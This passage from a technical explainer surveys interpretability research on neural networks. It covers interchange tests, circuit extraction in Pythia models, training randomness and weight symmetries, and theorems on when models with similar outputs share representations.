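The proof relies on each input producing distinct activations. The map can therefore identify the input from the activations, compute the algorithm's variables for it, and write them into the assigned coordinates. After a swap, the map can convert the new coordinates into activations that produce the output the algorithm predicts. The third assumption guarantees that such activations exist. The network then passes every interchange test, even though the map carried out the algorithm's steps.

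The original dog network is an exception because it represents ears alone and a watermark alone identically, which violates the second assumption. No map can recover which cue was present, so an algorithm that uses this information after the first layer can't match the network. Such collisions are probably rare in large networks. Sutter and colleagues show that, ignoring rounding, transformers, the networks behind current language models, almost surely have none at the start of training.

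Proving that a map exists doesn't mean anyone can find it, so they also trained maps on real models from Pythia, a family of open language models. These had between 31 million and 410 million weights. In one task, a sentence introduces two people, such as Juana and Kristi, and stops just before naming the person Kristi gives something to. The model should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has a single inner variable, which records whether the giver was named first or second, and it outputs the other name.

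When the map was a small neural network, interchange accuracy was 100% for untrained models of every size, with random weights. These models can't do the task, so they don't satisfy the theorem's fifth assumption. The accuracy was perfect because the maps had learned to do the task themselves.

However, the maps worked on new sentences only if the names in them had appeared in the maps' training examples, so a test with new names would have exposed them. Trained maps also don't always get near what the theorem allows. In a second task, which asks whether the vectors are equal in both of two pairs or unequal in both, one proposed algorithm stayed at about 50% even with the complicated maps. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the maps being too small.

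Most researchers avoid the problem by allowing only linear maps, which in these experiments could rotate or reflect the activations but not bend them. This is an improvement. For the largest Pythia model, the interchange accuracy with linear maps rose roughly along with the model's ability during training, and approached 100% only at the end. With a sufficiently complicated map, the accuracy was nearly perfect throughout training.

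The price is an assumption about how networks store information, known as the linear representation hypothesis. It holds that each piece of information occupies its own set of directions in the space of activations. Sutter and colleagues cite several findings against it as a general rule, including recurrent networks that store sequences non-linearly. (They also mention language models that arrange the days of the week in a circle, but a linear map could capture a circle if it set aside two coordinates for it.)

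Conclusions about which layer of a network performs a computation can depend on this assumption. In the vector task, linear maps matched the most natural algorithms well in the first two layers and much worse in the third, which suggests that the third layer no longer holds the relevant variables. But this difference between layers disappeared with non-linear maps. A linear map can miss a mechanism the network uses, and a more powerful map can produce a match to one it doesn't use. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to choose between these risks.

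Allowing only linear maps doesn't guarantee a unique answer either. In the XOR network with 12 placements, every step of every algorithm mapped to a single unit, which is the simplest kind of linear map.

### Circuits in language models

Nobody can list all the circuits of a language model, but researchers can extract circuits repeatedly and check whether the circuits match. These circuits usually consist of attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and MLP blocks, which process each position separately.

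In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion weights. They used the same task throughout and varied only the vocabulary. The model reads five words followed by a sixth, then ten unrelated words, then the first five again, and has to predict the sixth. The vocabulary came from four frequency bands, from rare to common words, or from a mixed condition, with three random word samples for each. The extraction procedure goes through the connections between a model's parts and removes each one if doing so barely changes the model's output.

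The circuits differed greatly; in the largest model, three from the same frequency band shared only 21–27% of their connections. Yet they were interchangeable in use, since a circuit from one sample was as accurate, to within about 2%, on another sample from the same band.

Circuits from different bands differed slightly more than circuits from the same band, and in the larger models those for rare words were bigger. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether this meant that the models process rare words differently. They started with the connections common to all conditions and added those found in only one. If the added connections were special to rare words, they should mainly have improved accuracy on rare words, but they helped in the other conditions between 81% and 97% as much as in their own, depending on the model. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers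 trained small transformers on a task with two rules that used different parts of the network, and the tests detected the difference.

A shared core of connections stayed stable. In all but the smallest model, the connections found in at least three of the five conditions gave at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The core also makes sense as a mechanism, because it contains most of the induction heads, which are known to copy repeated sequences.

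How well this core holds up depends on which connections are counted. The connections found in all five conditions kept 71% of the circuits' accuracy in the smallest model but only 14% in the largest. The largest model probably has more alternative routes for the same information, and each extraction keeps some and discards others. Many studies would miss this because they test a circuit with all the outgoing connections of its parts switched on, including those the procedure removed. Testing the strict core of the largest model that way raises its accuracy by 85 percentage points.

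A part can also recur in every circuit for a task without being very specific to that task. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, studied six tasks in five models with 2 to 4 billion weights. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they scored every part by estimating how much replacing its activation would change the answer, and took the top 10% as the circuit. When the parts were heads and blocks, typically 89% of an example's circuit consisted of parts that recurred in at least half of the examples. But disabling a task's recurring parts reduced accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than disabling the other tasks' recurring parts. With a second scoring method, the difference was 5.4 points. Most of the recurring parts were blocks that the models need for nearly everything.

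When the parts were individual neurons, the pattern reversed. Disabling a task's own neurons harmed performance on that task much more than disabling another task's neurons, but typically only 4% of an example's circuit recurred in at least half of the examples. The circuits also depended on the scoring method. For the same task, the two methods' circuits of heads and blocks had an overlap of 0.23 (the shared parts divided by all the parts in either circuit), while the first method's circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56.

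These results mean that finding the same mechanism in different networks is, on its own, weak evidence that it is the mechanism for a task. They don't refute the shared core in the copying task, where there is separate evidence about what the induction heads do.

Even a tie-breaking rule can create apparent agreement. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (Sheng and Fu, 2026) compares two networks that predict the next step of simple logical proofs. The ten highest-scoring attention heads in one network overlapped strongly with the ten in the other. But some heads had equal scores, and a fixed rule decided which of them to include. When ties were broken at random instead, the overlap fell sharply.

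### Smaller circuits and stricter tests

Méloux and colleagues found in their experiments that preferring the smallest of the many circuits still left more than one explanation. They also doubt that one extra unit is a good reason to reject an explanation that differs in other ways.

In the OR gate, the circuit with only A and the circuit with only B are equally small, and swapping A and B leaves the network unchanged, so no preference that treats the two units alike can choose between them. Both circuits also make wrong predictions when an experimenter forces the missing unit to 1. The larger circuit, containing both units, predicts every case correctly, but a preference for small circuits would discard it.

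Another approach is to make the network sparse by fixing most of its weights at zero during training, which tends to produce smaller and more readable circuits. One of Sheng and Fu's two networks had 75% of its weights fixed at zero, but they still found that claims about shared circuits depended on what they extracted and how they compared it. One narrower claim did hold up in a sparse network. Some proofs require two rules, and the circuits for these contained parts that the circuits for the single rules did not. When Sheng and Fu disabled those parts, accuracy fell on the combined proofs and stayed largely intact on the single-rule ones. This claim is about the effect of disabling particular parts, so it can be true even if many other circuits would also preserve the behaviour.

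Stricter causal tests are more promising. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that adding interventions to a test can only reduce the number of explanations that pass it perfectly. For the OR gate, forcing each unit separately reduces the number to one, but there we know in advance which interventions to try. In a large network, a backup route may be active for only some inputs, and finding the interventions that reveal it is an unsolved problem. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to account for all of the network's internal states, with a causal justification for anything it leaves out, but they don't show that this would leave only one explanation.

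Researchers who keep adding tests may end up with an explanation that is unique but no more readable than the weights, because a simplification will usually fail some intervention. For the OR gate, the only circuit that passes every test is the entire network.

A coarser description can avoid this. If we treat A and B as a single variable, "the input was 1", the redundancy disappears, and the account is simple and correct for every intervention that changes both units together. It doesn't cover interventions that change only one of them. Someone who wants to predict the network's normal behaviour doesn't need those cases, and some researchers argue that an explanation which predicts and controls a network well enough doesn't need to be the only one. But an engineer who hopes to remove the behaviour by deleting A needs to know about B.

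## Why do training randomness and architecture change a network's representations?

Redundant parts such as A and B make even one trained network hard to explain. Retraining adds another problem, because the new network may do the same computation with its units in a different order, or may compute something different.

### Where the randomness enters

Chance comes into training in several places:

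- The program draws the initial weights at random.
- It shuffles the training examples, often before every pass through them.
- It may alter the examples, for instance by flipping or cropping pictures.
- It may use dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units at each step.
- Graphics processors (GPUs) add up many numbers in parallel, in an order that can vary, and rounding makes the sum depend slightly on the order.

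Random seeds control everything on this list except hardware rounding. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) reports that with everything else fixed, the weights still diverged between runs within 100 training steps on a GPU, while runs on a CPU gave identical predictions.

Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, compared these sources of randomness by training 100 copies of an image classifier for each source while holding the others fixed. The copies were about 90% accurate, and two copies gave different answers on 10.5% to 10.7% of the test pictures, whichever source varied. When the only difference was a change to one initial weight, by the smallest amount the computer can represent, the copies still disagreed on 10.6% of the pictures, so a tiny amount of randomness had about the same effect as a larger amount.

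The sources of randomness don't always have equal effects. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, found that among copies of similar accuracy, varying the initial weights often caused more disagreement than varying the data order or dropout. The length of training also matters. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) reports that with a single pass through the data, varying one source gave 25–40% less variance in accuracy than varying all of them. Summers and Dinneen trained for 500 passes, which probably gave small differences more time to grow.

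### How a tiny difference grows

In one pair of networks that differed by one bit at the start, accuracy differed by 0.18 percentage points after the first training pass, 2.33 after the second and 10.42 after the third. By the end of training, the two networks had similar accuracies of 90.0% and 90.12%.

Each training step calculates its adjustment from the current weights, so a difference in the weights changes the next adjustment. A linear model with no hidden layer has a bowl-shaped loss (the measure of error that training reduces), so every run moves toward the same minimum despite these differences. When Summers and Dinneen repeated the one-bit experiment with linear models, all the copies made the same predictions. Adding a single hidden layer brought the variation back. The loss of such a network has many low regions, and a small early change can determine which one a run ends up in.

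In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) tested whether a small change to a network's weights leads training to a different region of low loss. They copied a network partway through training, slightly changed the weights of one copy, and trained both with the same data order and other random choices. They then averaged the two sets of weights in varying proportions and measured how far the loss rose above that of the two trained copies, a rise called the loss barrier. Changing a single weight at the start was enough to produce a barrier, but the same small changes had much less effect after only 0.5% of the training. Slower early training and a wider, shallower network both reduced the barriers, but didn't remove them even when combined.

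Summers and Dinneen found that sensitivity lasts longer. When they introduced randomness only after 50 of the 500 passes, final accuracies varied nearly as much as before. This is compatible with the finding of Kwok and colleagues, who gave one nudge and looked for barriers, while Summers and Dinneen let the randomness continue and measured accuracy. Two networks in the same low-loss region can still classify individual pictures differently.

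### Different weights, same function

A symmetry is a change to the weights that doesn't change the network's output for any input. Suppose a network has one input x and two hidden units, ReLU(3x) and ReLU(x − 1), where ReLU(z) means max(0, z). Its output weights are 2 and −1.

| Version | Hidden units | Output weights | Activations at x = 2 | Output at x = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | ReLU(3x), ReLU(x − 1) | 2, −1 | (6, 1) | 12 − 1 = 11 |
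| Units swapped | ReLU(x − 1), ReLU(3x) | −1, 2 | (1, 6) | −1 + 12 = 11 |
| First unit doubled | ReLU(6x), ReLU(x − 1) | 1, −1 | (12, 1) | 12 − 1 = 11 |

Swapping two units along with their weights doesn't change the output because the output is a sum, and the order of its terms doesn't matter. A layer with n units has n! possible orders, which is 6 for three units and 3,628,800 for ten. In a network with several layers, the counts for each layer are multiplied together. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) gives about 10³⁴⁹⁸ orderings for a network with three layers of 512 units, compared with roughly 10⁸² atoms in the observable universe.

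Doubling a ReLU unit's input weights and bias doubles its output, because ReLU(2z) = 2 × ReLU(z), so halving its output weight leaves the network's function unchanged. The same is true for any positive factor if the output weight is divided by it, so infinitely many sets of weights compute the same function.

Rescaling can change which inputs look similar when we compare their activations. In the original network, the inputs x = 1 and x = 2 have the activations (3, 0) and (6, 1), which point in nearly the same direction (their cosine similarity is 0.99, where 1 means the same direction). If we divide the first unit's input weight by 6 and multiply its output weight by 6, the network still computes the same function, but the activations become (0.5, 0) and (1, 1), and their similarity falls to 0.71. Swapping units doesn't change any of these similarities.

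Spare units allow much larger changes. We could add a third unit, ReLU(5 − x), with an output weight of zero. At x = 2, the activations would be (6, 1, 3) and the output would still be 11. We could also duplicate a unit and divide its output weight between the two copies. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) proves that, in networks with one hidden layer, a broad class of symmetries affects activations only by adding, duplicating and rescaling features. The paper also constructs networks that compute exactly the same function but whose patterns of similarity between inputs are almost uncorrelated. Training may avoid many of these arrangements, for example if it favours small weights.

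### Same answers on the task, different function

The XOR network from earlier computes h₁ − 2h₂, with h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1). Another network of the same size solves XOR with different units, ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁), which it adds together.

| Input | Activations, earlier network | Output | Activations, other network | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |
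| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 | (1, 0) | 1 |
| (0, 1) | (1, 0) | 1 | (0, 1) | 1 |
| (1, 1) | (2, 1) | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | (1, 0) | 1 | (0, 0) | 0 |

The networks give the same outputs on the four inputs that define the task but different outputs halfway between them. A symmetry never changes any output, so no symmetry can turn one network into the other. The earlier network also gives (1, 0) and (0, 1) the same representation, while the other network does this for (0, 0) and (1, 1).

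When Theiss and colleagues trained two-unit ReLU networks on XOR from random starting weights, the solutions fell into two families that compute different functions. The patterns of similarity in one family were nearly uncorrelated with those in the other.

If two copies of an image classifier differed only by a symmetry, they would agree on every picture, so a disagreement on more than 10% of the pictures means they compute different functions. They could still be mostly the same network with its units shuffled, plus some smaller differences.

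### Putting the units back in order

One way to find out is to undo the shuffling and see what differences remain. Suppose we average the weights of the three-weight-pair example above with those of its swapped version. Both units become ReLU(2x − 0.5) and both output weights become 0.5, so the output at x = 2 is 3.5 instead of 11. If we swap the units back before averaging, we get the original network and its output of 11. The order of the units alone can therefore cause a loss barrier.

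Rahim Entezari and colleagues conjectured that this explains most barriers between networks trained in the usual way. Ainsworth and colleagues tested the conjecture by pairing up the units of two networks in three ways: matching units that respond alike to the same inputs, matching units with similar weights, and searching for the pairing that gives the averaged network the lowest loss. All three methods removed the barrier on handwritten digits. The barrier also disappeared for very wide versions of ResNet, a common image classifier, on small photographs. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, it fell by 67%, and a barrier remained for networks of ordinary width.

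The pairing of neurons between two networks seems to be stable during training. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) found that the same reordering of neurons can align two fully trained networks and their partly trained versions at each stage.

But a missing barrier is weaker evidence of a shared computation than it looks, because two networks that work quite differently could also lack one if they were wide enough. In *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2025) averaged very wide networks without reordering their neurons, and the result was almost as accurate as the originals. For a ResNet 32 times the normal width, accuracy fell by about 2.7 percentage points without reordering and 5.1 with it. Random reordering did no harm either. Their explanation is that each network uses only a small part of the space available in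 each layer, so the averaged network can run both computations side by side and combine the answers.

A barrier that remains after reordering is ambiguous too, because nobody can try all 10³⁴⁹⁸ orderings, so a better one may exist. The twins provide the best evidence for real differences. Kwok and colleagues found that reordering units didn't reduce the barrier between the twins at all, although similar methods do help with networks that start from different weights. They concluded that the twins had probably learned different functions.

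### What the architecture contributes

Width can increase variation or reduce it. A wider layer has more spare units and more possible orderings of its units, so it can represent the same function in more ways, but the wide, shallow network in the twin experiment was the least sensitive to nudges. Greater depth seems to increase variation. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) retrained small language models and found that attention heads in the middle layers differed most between copies, especially in deeper models. Weight decay, a training setting that keeps weights small, made the heads more alike across copies.

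The connections between units limit which reorderings are possible. In a plain stack of layers, we can reorder the units in each hidden layer separately. A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights over a picture. We can reorder its output channels, but not the positions within the grid. *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) points out that reordering those positions would produce a different operation.

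The nonlinearity determines whether single units are natural parts of the network. Suppose two units receive the values (1, −1). ReLU turns these into (1, 0). If we first rotate the values by a quarter turn, they become (1, 1), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). The network's function therefore depends on where the axes are. *Scale Equivariant Graph Metanetworks* (2024) states a theorem that, for a broad class of nonlinearities that act on each unit separately, the only invertible linear changes that can pass through the nonlinearity are reorderings combined with a rescaling of each unit. Single units are then natural parts, though they may still respond to several unrelated things.

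Transformers also have a residual stream, a list of numbers that every layer reads from and adds to. The only nonlinear operation on the stream is normalisation, which rescales the whole list. If we rotate the stream and adjust the weights that read and write it to match, the network's output stays the same. The rotation has to be the same in every layer because all the layers share the stream. No single number in the stream is therefore special to the function the network computes. Training could still favour some axes, though, because common training methods adjust each weight separately.

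In *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025) found that transformers aligned better when the residual stream could be rotated as well as reordered. Averaging small image transformers without alignment gave a loss barrier of 1.69, which fell to 0.45 with reordering alone and to zero when rotation was also allowed. For two small language models, the corresponding barriers were 4.35, 1.58 and 0.41.

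The table lists the freedom in several common network parts, following Theus and colleagues; *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025); and *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026). An attention head compares vectors called queries and keys to select which earlier words to use.

| Part of the network | Changes that can leave the output the same | What is arbitrary |
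|---|---|---|
| Hidden layer with ReLU | Reordering, positive rescaling | Order and scale of units |
| Hidden layer with tanh | Reordering, sign flips | Order and sign of units |
| Hidden layer without a nonlinearity | Any reversible linear map | Axes, lengths and angles |
| Residual stream | Rotation, reflection | Axes |
| Queries and keys | Any reversible linear map of the queries, undone in the keys | Axes, lengths and angles |

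An attention head uses only the dot products of its queries and keys, so the vectors themselves can change in many ways without affecting its output. For example, the queries (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles. If we triple the first coordinate of every query and divide the first coordinate of every key by three, the dot products stay the same, but the two queries become (3, 1) and (3, −1), and their cosine similarity rises from 0 to 0.8. Some transformers encode word positions by rotating queries and keys, which rules out some of these changes, but Yao and colleagues show that enough remain possible to make the angles arbitrary. So if a researcher reports that two queries are similar, they could still look unrelated under another set of weights that computes the same function.

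## How much of a representation does the training objective determine?

A training objective scores only a network's outputs, and the symmetries described above allow its internal representations to vary widely without changing those outputs. This variation has limits, and for the last hidden layer, a theorem establishes how much is possible.

### What unlimited data can settle

Suppose a kitchen scale adds the same unknown constant to every weight. Over thousands of weighings, an apple averages 250 grams and a pear averages 300. The apple might weigh 150 grams on a scale that adds 100, or 200 grams on a scale that adds 50. Both possibilities predict the same readings, so further weighing can't decide between them. The apple's weight is therefore not identifiable, although the 50-gram difference between the fruits is. In statistical terms, the weights are identifiable up to a common shift.

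In general, a model with parameters θ is identifiable if two settings that predict the same data must be the same setting:

p_θ = p_θ′ implies θ = θ′.

A neural network's predictions don't determine its weights, because swapping two hidden units changes the weights but not the predictions. In *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (2020), Roeder, Metz and Kingma therefore asked the weaker question of whether the predictions determine the network's representation up to a linear map.

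### Scores as inner products

Most classifiers and language models share the same final step. The network turns an input x into a vector f(x), called the embedding, which is the representation in its last hidden layer. Every possible label y has a vector g(y) of its own, called the unembedding. The score of a label is the inner product f(x)·g(y), which multiplies matching coordinates and adds up the results. The network then converts the scores into probabilities:

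p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′)),

where the sum runs over all labels y′. In a language model such as GPT-2, x is the text so far and the labels are the possible next tokens (words or pieces of words).

Suppose a model gives a picture the embedding (2, 1), and there are three labels. The last two columns of the table describe a second model, which gives the same picture the embedding (3, 1).

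| Label | Unembedding | Score | Probability | Unembedding, second model | Score, second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | (1, 0) | 2 | 73% | (1, −1) | 2 |
| Cat | (0, 1) | 1 | 27% | (0, 1) | 1 |
| Horse | (−1, −1) | −3 | 0.5% | (−1, 0) | −3 |

The second model applies a matrix A to every embedding, turning (a, b) into (a + b, b). It applies the inverse transpose of A to every unembedding, turning (c, d) into (c, d − c). The two changes cancel in every score, and this works for any invertible matrix:

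(Af)·(A⁻ᵀg) = fᵀAᵀA⁻ᵀg = f·g.

The training data therefore determines the embeddings at best up to an invertible linear map, so their axes, lengths and angles are arbitrary, as they are for attention queries.

### The linear identifiability theorem

Roeder and colleagues proved that, under three conditions, no other freedom remains:

- Both models have embeddings with the same number of coordinates, M.
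- They give every label exactly the same probability on every input.
- They satisfy a diversity condition, which requires the embeddings, and the differences between unembeddings, to vary in all M directions.

A single invertible matrix A then relates the two models' embeddings, f and f′, so that f(x) = Af′(x) for every input x. The inverse transpose of A maps differences between unembeddings in the second model to the corresponding differences in the first.

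The proof uses ratios of probabilities. Dividing the probability of "dog" by that of "horse" cancels the sum in the denominator, and the logarithm of the ratio is f(x)·(g(dog) − g(horse)). In the example this is 2 − (−3) = 5, and the corresponding value for "cat" and "horse" is 4. The first model's unembedding differences are (2, 1) and (1, 2), so its embedding (f₁, f₂) must satisfy

2f₁ + f₂ = 5 and f₁ + 2f₂ = 4.

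The only solution is (2, 1). Any model with the same probabilities must satisfy two equations with its own unembedding differences on the left and the same values, 5 and 4, on the right. Each model's embedding is therefore a linear function of the same log-ratios, so the embeddings are linear functions of each other. The matrix A depends only on the unembeddings, so it is the same for every picture.

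Solving for M coordinates requires M independent equations, and so at least M + 1 labels. The smallest version of GPT-2 has enough tokens to meet this minimum, with about 50,000 for 768 embedding coordinates. But an image classifier with ten labels has at most nine independent equations, which is too few to solve for 512 coordinates.

*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) drops the diversity condition and allows the models to have different numbers of coordinates. A linear map still relates the parts of the embeddings that affect the output, but the other parts can differ in any way. For example, we could give every embedding above a third coordinate and set the third coordinate of every unembedding to zero. The new coordinate could record which camera took the picture without changing any probability.

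*A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning* (Sevetlidis, 2026) draws a general rule from such ignored coordinates. We can infer a property of a network's representation from its outputs only if every permitted representation that produces those outputs has the property. So a dog classifier's representation may contain a watermark that never affects its output.

Models with the same output probabilities must share some properties of their representations. For example, a linear function of a sentence's embedding might predict how a language model would answer the question "Is the text written in English?" Marconato and colleagues proved that either all models with the same output probabilities have this property or none do, as long as the function depends only on parts of the embedding that affect the output. Directions that are parallel in one model may not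 be parallel in another with the same outputs, because the parts of the embedding that don't affect the output can differ. For example, the step from "easy" to "easiest" may be parallel to the step from "lucky" to "luckiest" in only one of the two models.

Real networks don't meet the condition of exactly equal outputs. Training stops before reaching the optimum, which may be impossible to reach. For example, the formula above gives every possible continuation of a text a probability above zero, even though some never occur.

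Roeder and colleagues therefore used the mean canonical correlation to measure how close trained networks' representations are to being linearly related. It is 1 if a linear map turns one representation into the other and 0 if they have no linear relationship. In an artificial task that met all the theorem's conditions, the correlation reached its maximum within about 4,000 training steps. On small photographs, retrained copies became more alike with more data and with more hidden units. Across four sizes of GPT-2, the last layers were more alike than three earlier layers. This fits the theorem, which covers only the last layer, but models of different sizes don't have equal outputs, so the result supports it only indirectly.

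### Almost the same outputs

If exactly equal outputs imply linearly related embeddings, one might expect almost equal outputs to imply almost linearly related ones. Whether they do depends on how we measure "almost equal". The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for one input is

KL = Σ p(y | x) log [p(y | x) / p′(y | x)].

The KL divergence between two models is zero only if they agree exactly. Standard training amounts to reducing the KL divergence between the data and the model. But each term in the divergence is multiplied by the label's probability, so large disagreements about very unlikely labels add little to it.

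In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) used this to construct pairs of models. The KL divergence between the two models can be made arbitrarily small, even though no linear map relates their embeddings. In the first model, the unembeddings of the four labels "dog", "cat", "ship" and "truck" have the same length ρ and point east, north, west and south. Each picture's embedding is at distance 1 from the centre, in the direction of its label's unembedding. The second model swaps the directions of "cat" and "ship", for both the unembeddings and the embeddings of the pictures with those labels.

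No linear map can turn the first arrangement into the second. Dogs are in the east in both models, so a linear map would have to keep the opposite point, in the west, where it is. But ships are in the west in the first model and in the north in the second.

Both models nevertheless classify every picture correctly. For a picture of a dog, the first model gives "cat" a score of 0 and "ship" a score of −ρ, and the second model swaps these scores. The table shows what happens when the unembeddings grow while the embeddings stay fixed.

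| Length ρ | Probability of "dog", both models | "Cat" compared with "ship", first model | "Cat" compared with "ship", second model | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 90.7% | 20 times as likely | 1/20 as likely | 0.129 |
| 6 | 99.5% | 403 times as likely | 1/403 as likely | 0.015 |
| 9 | 99.98% | 8,103 times as likely | 1/8,103 as likely | 0.001 |

For a picture of a dog, the models differ more and more in how likely they make "cat" relative to "ship", but they give both labels so little probability that the KL divergence approaches zero. The numbers are the same for the other three kinds of picture. In a simulation by Nielsen and colleagues, increasing the length from 3 to 18 reduced the KL divergence from 0.8866 to 0.0001, while the mean canonical correlation never rose above 0.001.

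The same construction gives two models arbitrarily small error on any dataset in which each input has one correct label, so a lower training loss does not guarantee similar representations. But the proof shows only that such pairs of models exist, and training might never produce them.

Nielsen and colleagues looked for the effect by training ten copies of an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They restricted the embeddings to two coordinates, so that each class formed a visible cluster. "Automobile" and "truck" were neighbours in all ten copies, and so were "cat" and "dog". But "airplane" and "bird" were neighbours in only five. In four others "frog" lay between them, and in the last the order differed even more. The researchers suggest that separating very similar classes would reduce accuracy, while the other classes can be placed in several equally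 good ways.

In one pair of copies, "truck" lay between "automobile" and "ship" in one copy and between "automobile" and "horse" in the other. Their test losses were nearly equal, at 1.19 and 1.18 (guessing uniformly among ten classes gives 2.3), but the mean canonical correlation was only 0.55. This is good evidence that equal performance doesn't imply similar embeddings. It is weaker evidence for the theorem about KL divergence, because the divergence between these copies was about 1.1, far from zero. Two coordinates are also very few for ten classes. With more coordinates, a class could be close to several others at once, and the order might matter less.

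### A distance that does guarantee similarity

A measure that rules out such pairs has to be sensitive to differences in the probabilities of unlikely labels. The first one that Nielsen and colleagues proposed compares the models' log-probabilities, rescaled by how much they vary. If this distance is at most ε, then the dissimilarity between the representations, measured on a scale from 0 to 1, is at most 2Mε, where M is the number of coordinates. For two coordinates, this bound is informative only if ε is below 0.25, and the CIFAR-10 pair had a distance of about 1.55. For 768 coordinates, ε would have to be below 0.00065.

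A simpler distance followed in Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*. It compares the scores themselves, which are also called logits, after shifting them so that they average zero for each input. If u(x) and u′(x) are the two models' lists of scores, the squared distance is

d² = average over inputs of ‖u(x) − u′(x)‖².

In the four-label example, the scores of "cat" and "ship" each differ by ρ for a picture of a dog, so d = √2 × ρ. This distance grows from 4.2 to 12.7 as ρ goes from 3 to 9, while the KL divergence falls. The guarantee is

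mean canonical correlation ≥ 1 − d² / (Mμ),

where μ measures how much the first model's scores vary in the direction in which they vary least, among the M directions the embeddings can affect. In the example, μ = ρ² and M = 2, so the bound is 0 for every ρ, and longer unembeddings don't improve it. The actual correlation is 0.5, because a linear map can still match one of the two directions.

A small KL divergence does limit this distance if neither model ever gives a label a probability below some floor τ. But the limit is very loose:

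d² ≤ (4 (log τ)² / τ) × KL.

With 50,000 tokens, τ can be at most 1/50,000, so the factor in front of the KL divergence is at least 23 million.

The choice of distance matters in distillation, where a student network learns to imitate a teacher's outputs. Nielsen and colleagues trained some students to reduce the KL divergence and others to match the teacher's scores. On an artificial task, teachers and students were all 99.9% accurate, but the mean canonical correlation with the teacher was 0.58 for the KL students and 0.999 for the score-matching students. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the KL students had a correlation of 0.515 and an accuracy of 48%, while the score-matching students had a correlation of about 0.765 and an accuracy of 49%.

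They also used pictures of birds with labelled attributes, such as crest colour. A linear readout could recover the attributes from the teacher's embeddings with high accuracy. From the KL students' embeddings it did barely better than chance, although these students classified the birds slightly better than the teacher. So an explanation in terms of crest colour can hold for a teacher and fail for a student that performs just as well. The cause is less clear, because the score-matching students also ended up with a lower KL divergence than the KL students on both the birds and the artificial task, so they may simply have imitated their teachers better.

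### Layers before the last

All these results depend on the linear step from embedding to score. Most research on features and circuits concerns earlier layers, which affect the output through nonlinear operations. In *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning*, Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026) proved a result for these layers that requires a different assumption.

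A network can be viewed as an encoder, which computes the representation at the layer of interest, followed by a decoder, which turns that representation into the output. Suppose all perfectly trained copies give the same outputs. If each copy's decoder preserved distances exactly, two inputs would be as far apart in the representation as in the output. The distances between representations would then be the same in every copy, so the copies' representations could differ only by a rigid motion (a rotation, reflection or shift).

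Real decoders stretch and shrink distances. If they do so locally by a factor of at most 1 + L, the theorem states that the representations of two copies match after a rigid motion, up to an error of

ε = c √(2L + L²) Δ,

where c and Δ don't depend on the model. The square root makes the error grow quickly at first. It is 0 for L = 0, but 0.14 for a distortion of 1% and 0.46 for a distortion of 10%, before multiplying by the constants.

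A classifier's decoder may distort distances far more than this, because it must give different pictures of dogs the same output. In the two XOR networks from earlier, each decoder merges points that are far apart, and the two representations differ by more than a rigid motion. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that the distortion is hard to measure in practice, but say several common training techniques tend to reduce it. The error ε also accounts only for this distortion, not for imperfect training.

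Experiments with autoencoders, networks that compress an input and then reconstruct it, support the predicted relationship. In pairs trained on handwritten digits, the two networks' representations matched better after a rigid motion when training limited how much the decoder could stretch distances.

### Finding shared axes

If two copies differ by a rotation, their individual coordinates still can't be compared. Independent component analysis (ICA) can remove much of this ambiguity. Engineers use it to separate two voices when two microphones have each recorded a different mixture of them. A mixture of independent signals usually has a distribution closer to a bell curve than the signals themselves do, so ICA searches for the directions in which the data look least like a bell curve.

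The first step is to whiten the representation, which means rescaling the activations so that they vary equally in every direction and have no correlations. This reduces an unknown linear map to an unknown rotation or reflection. Independent component analysis (ICA) then picks the axes, leaving only their order and signs arbitrary. Nelson and colleagues proved that if ICA can find clear axes, a small mismatch between two copies before this procedure leads to a small mismatch after it. ICA can't find clear axes if the activations follow a bell curve in every direction, because rotating the whitened activations then leaves their distribution unchanged.

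They tested this on pairs of independently trained models, measuring the average mismatch as a fraction of the representation's diameter.

| Pair | Best reordering of coordinates | After ICA | Best rigid motion | Best linear map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two Pythia language models (160 million weights) | 0.219 | 0.202 | 0.150 | 0.131 |
| Two ResNet-18 image classifiers | 0.382 | 0.312 | 0.206 | 0.175 |

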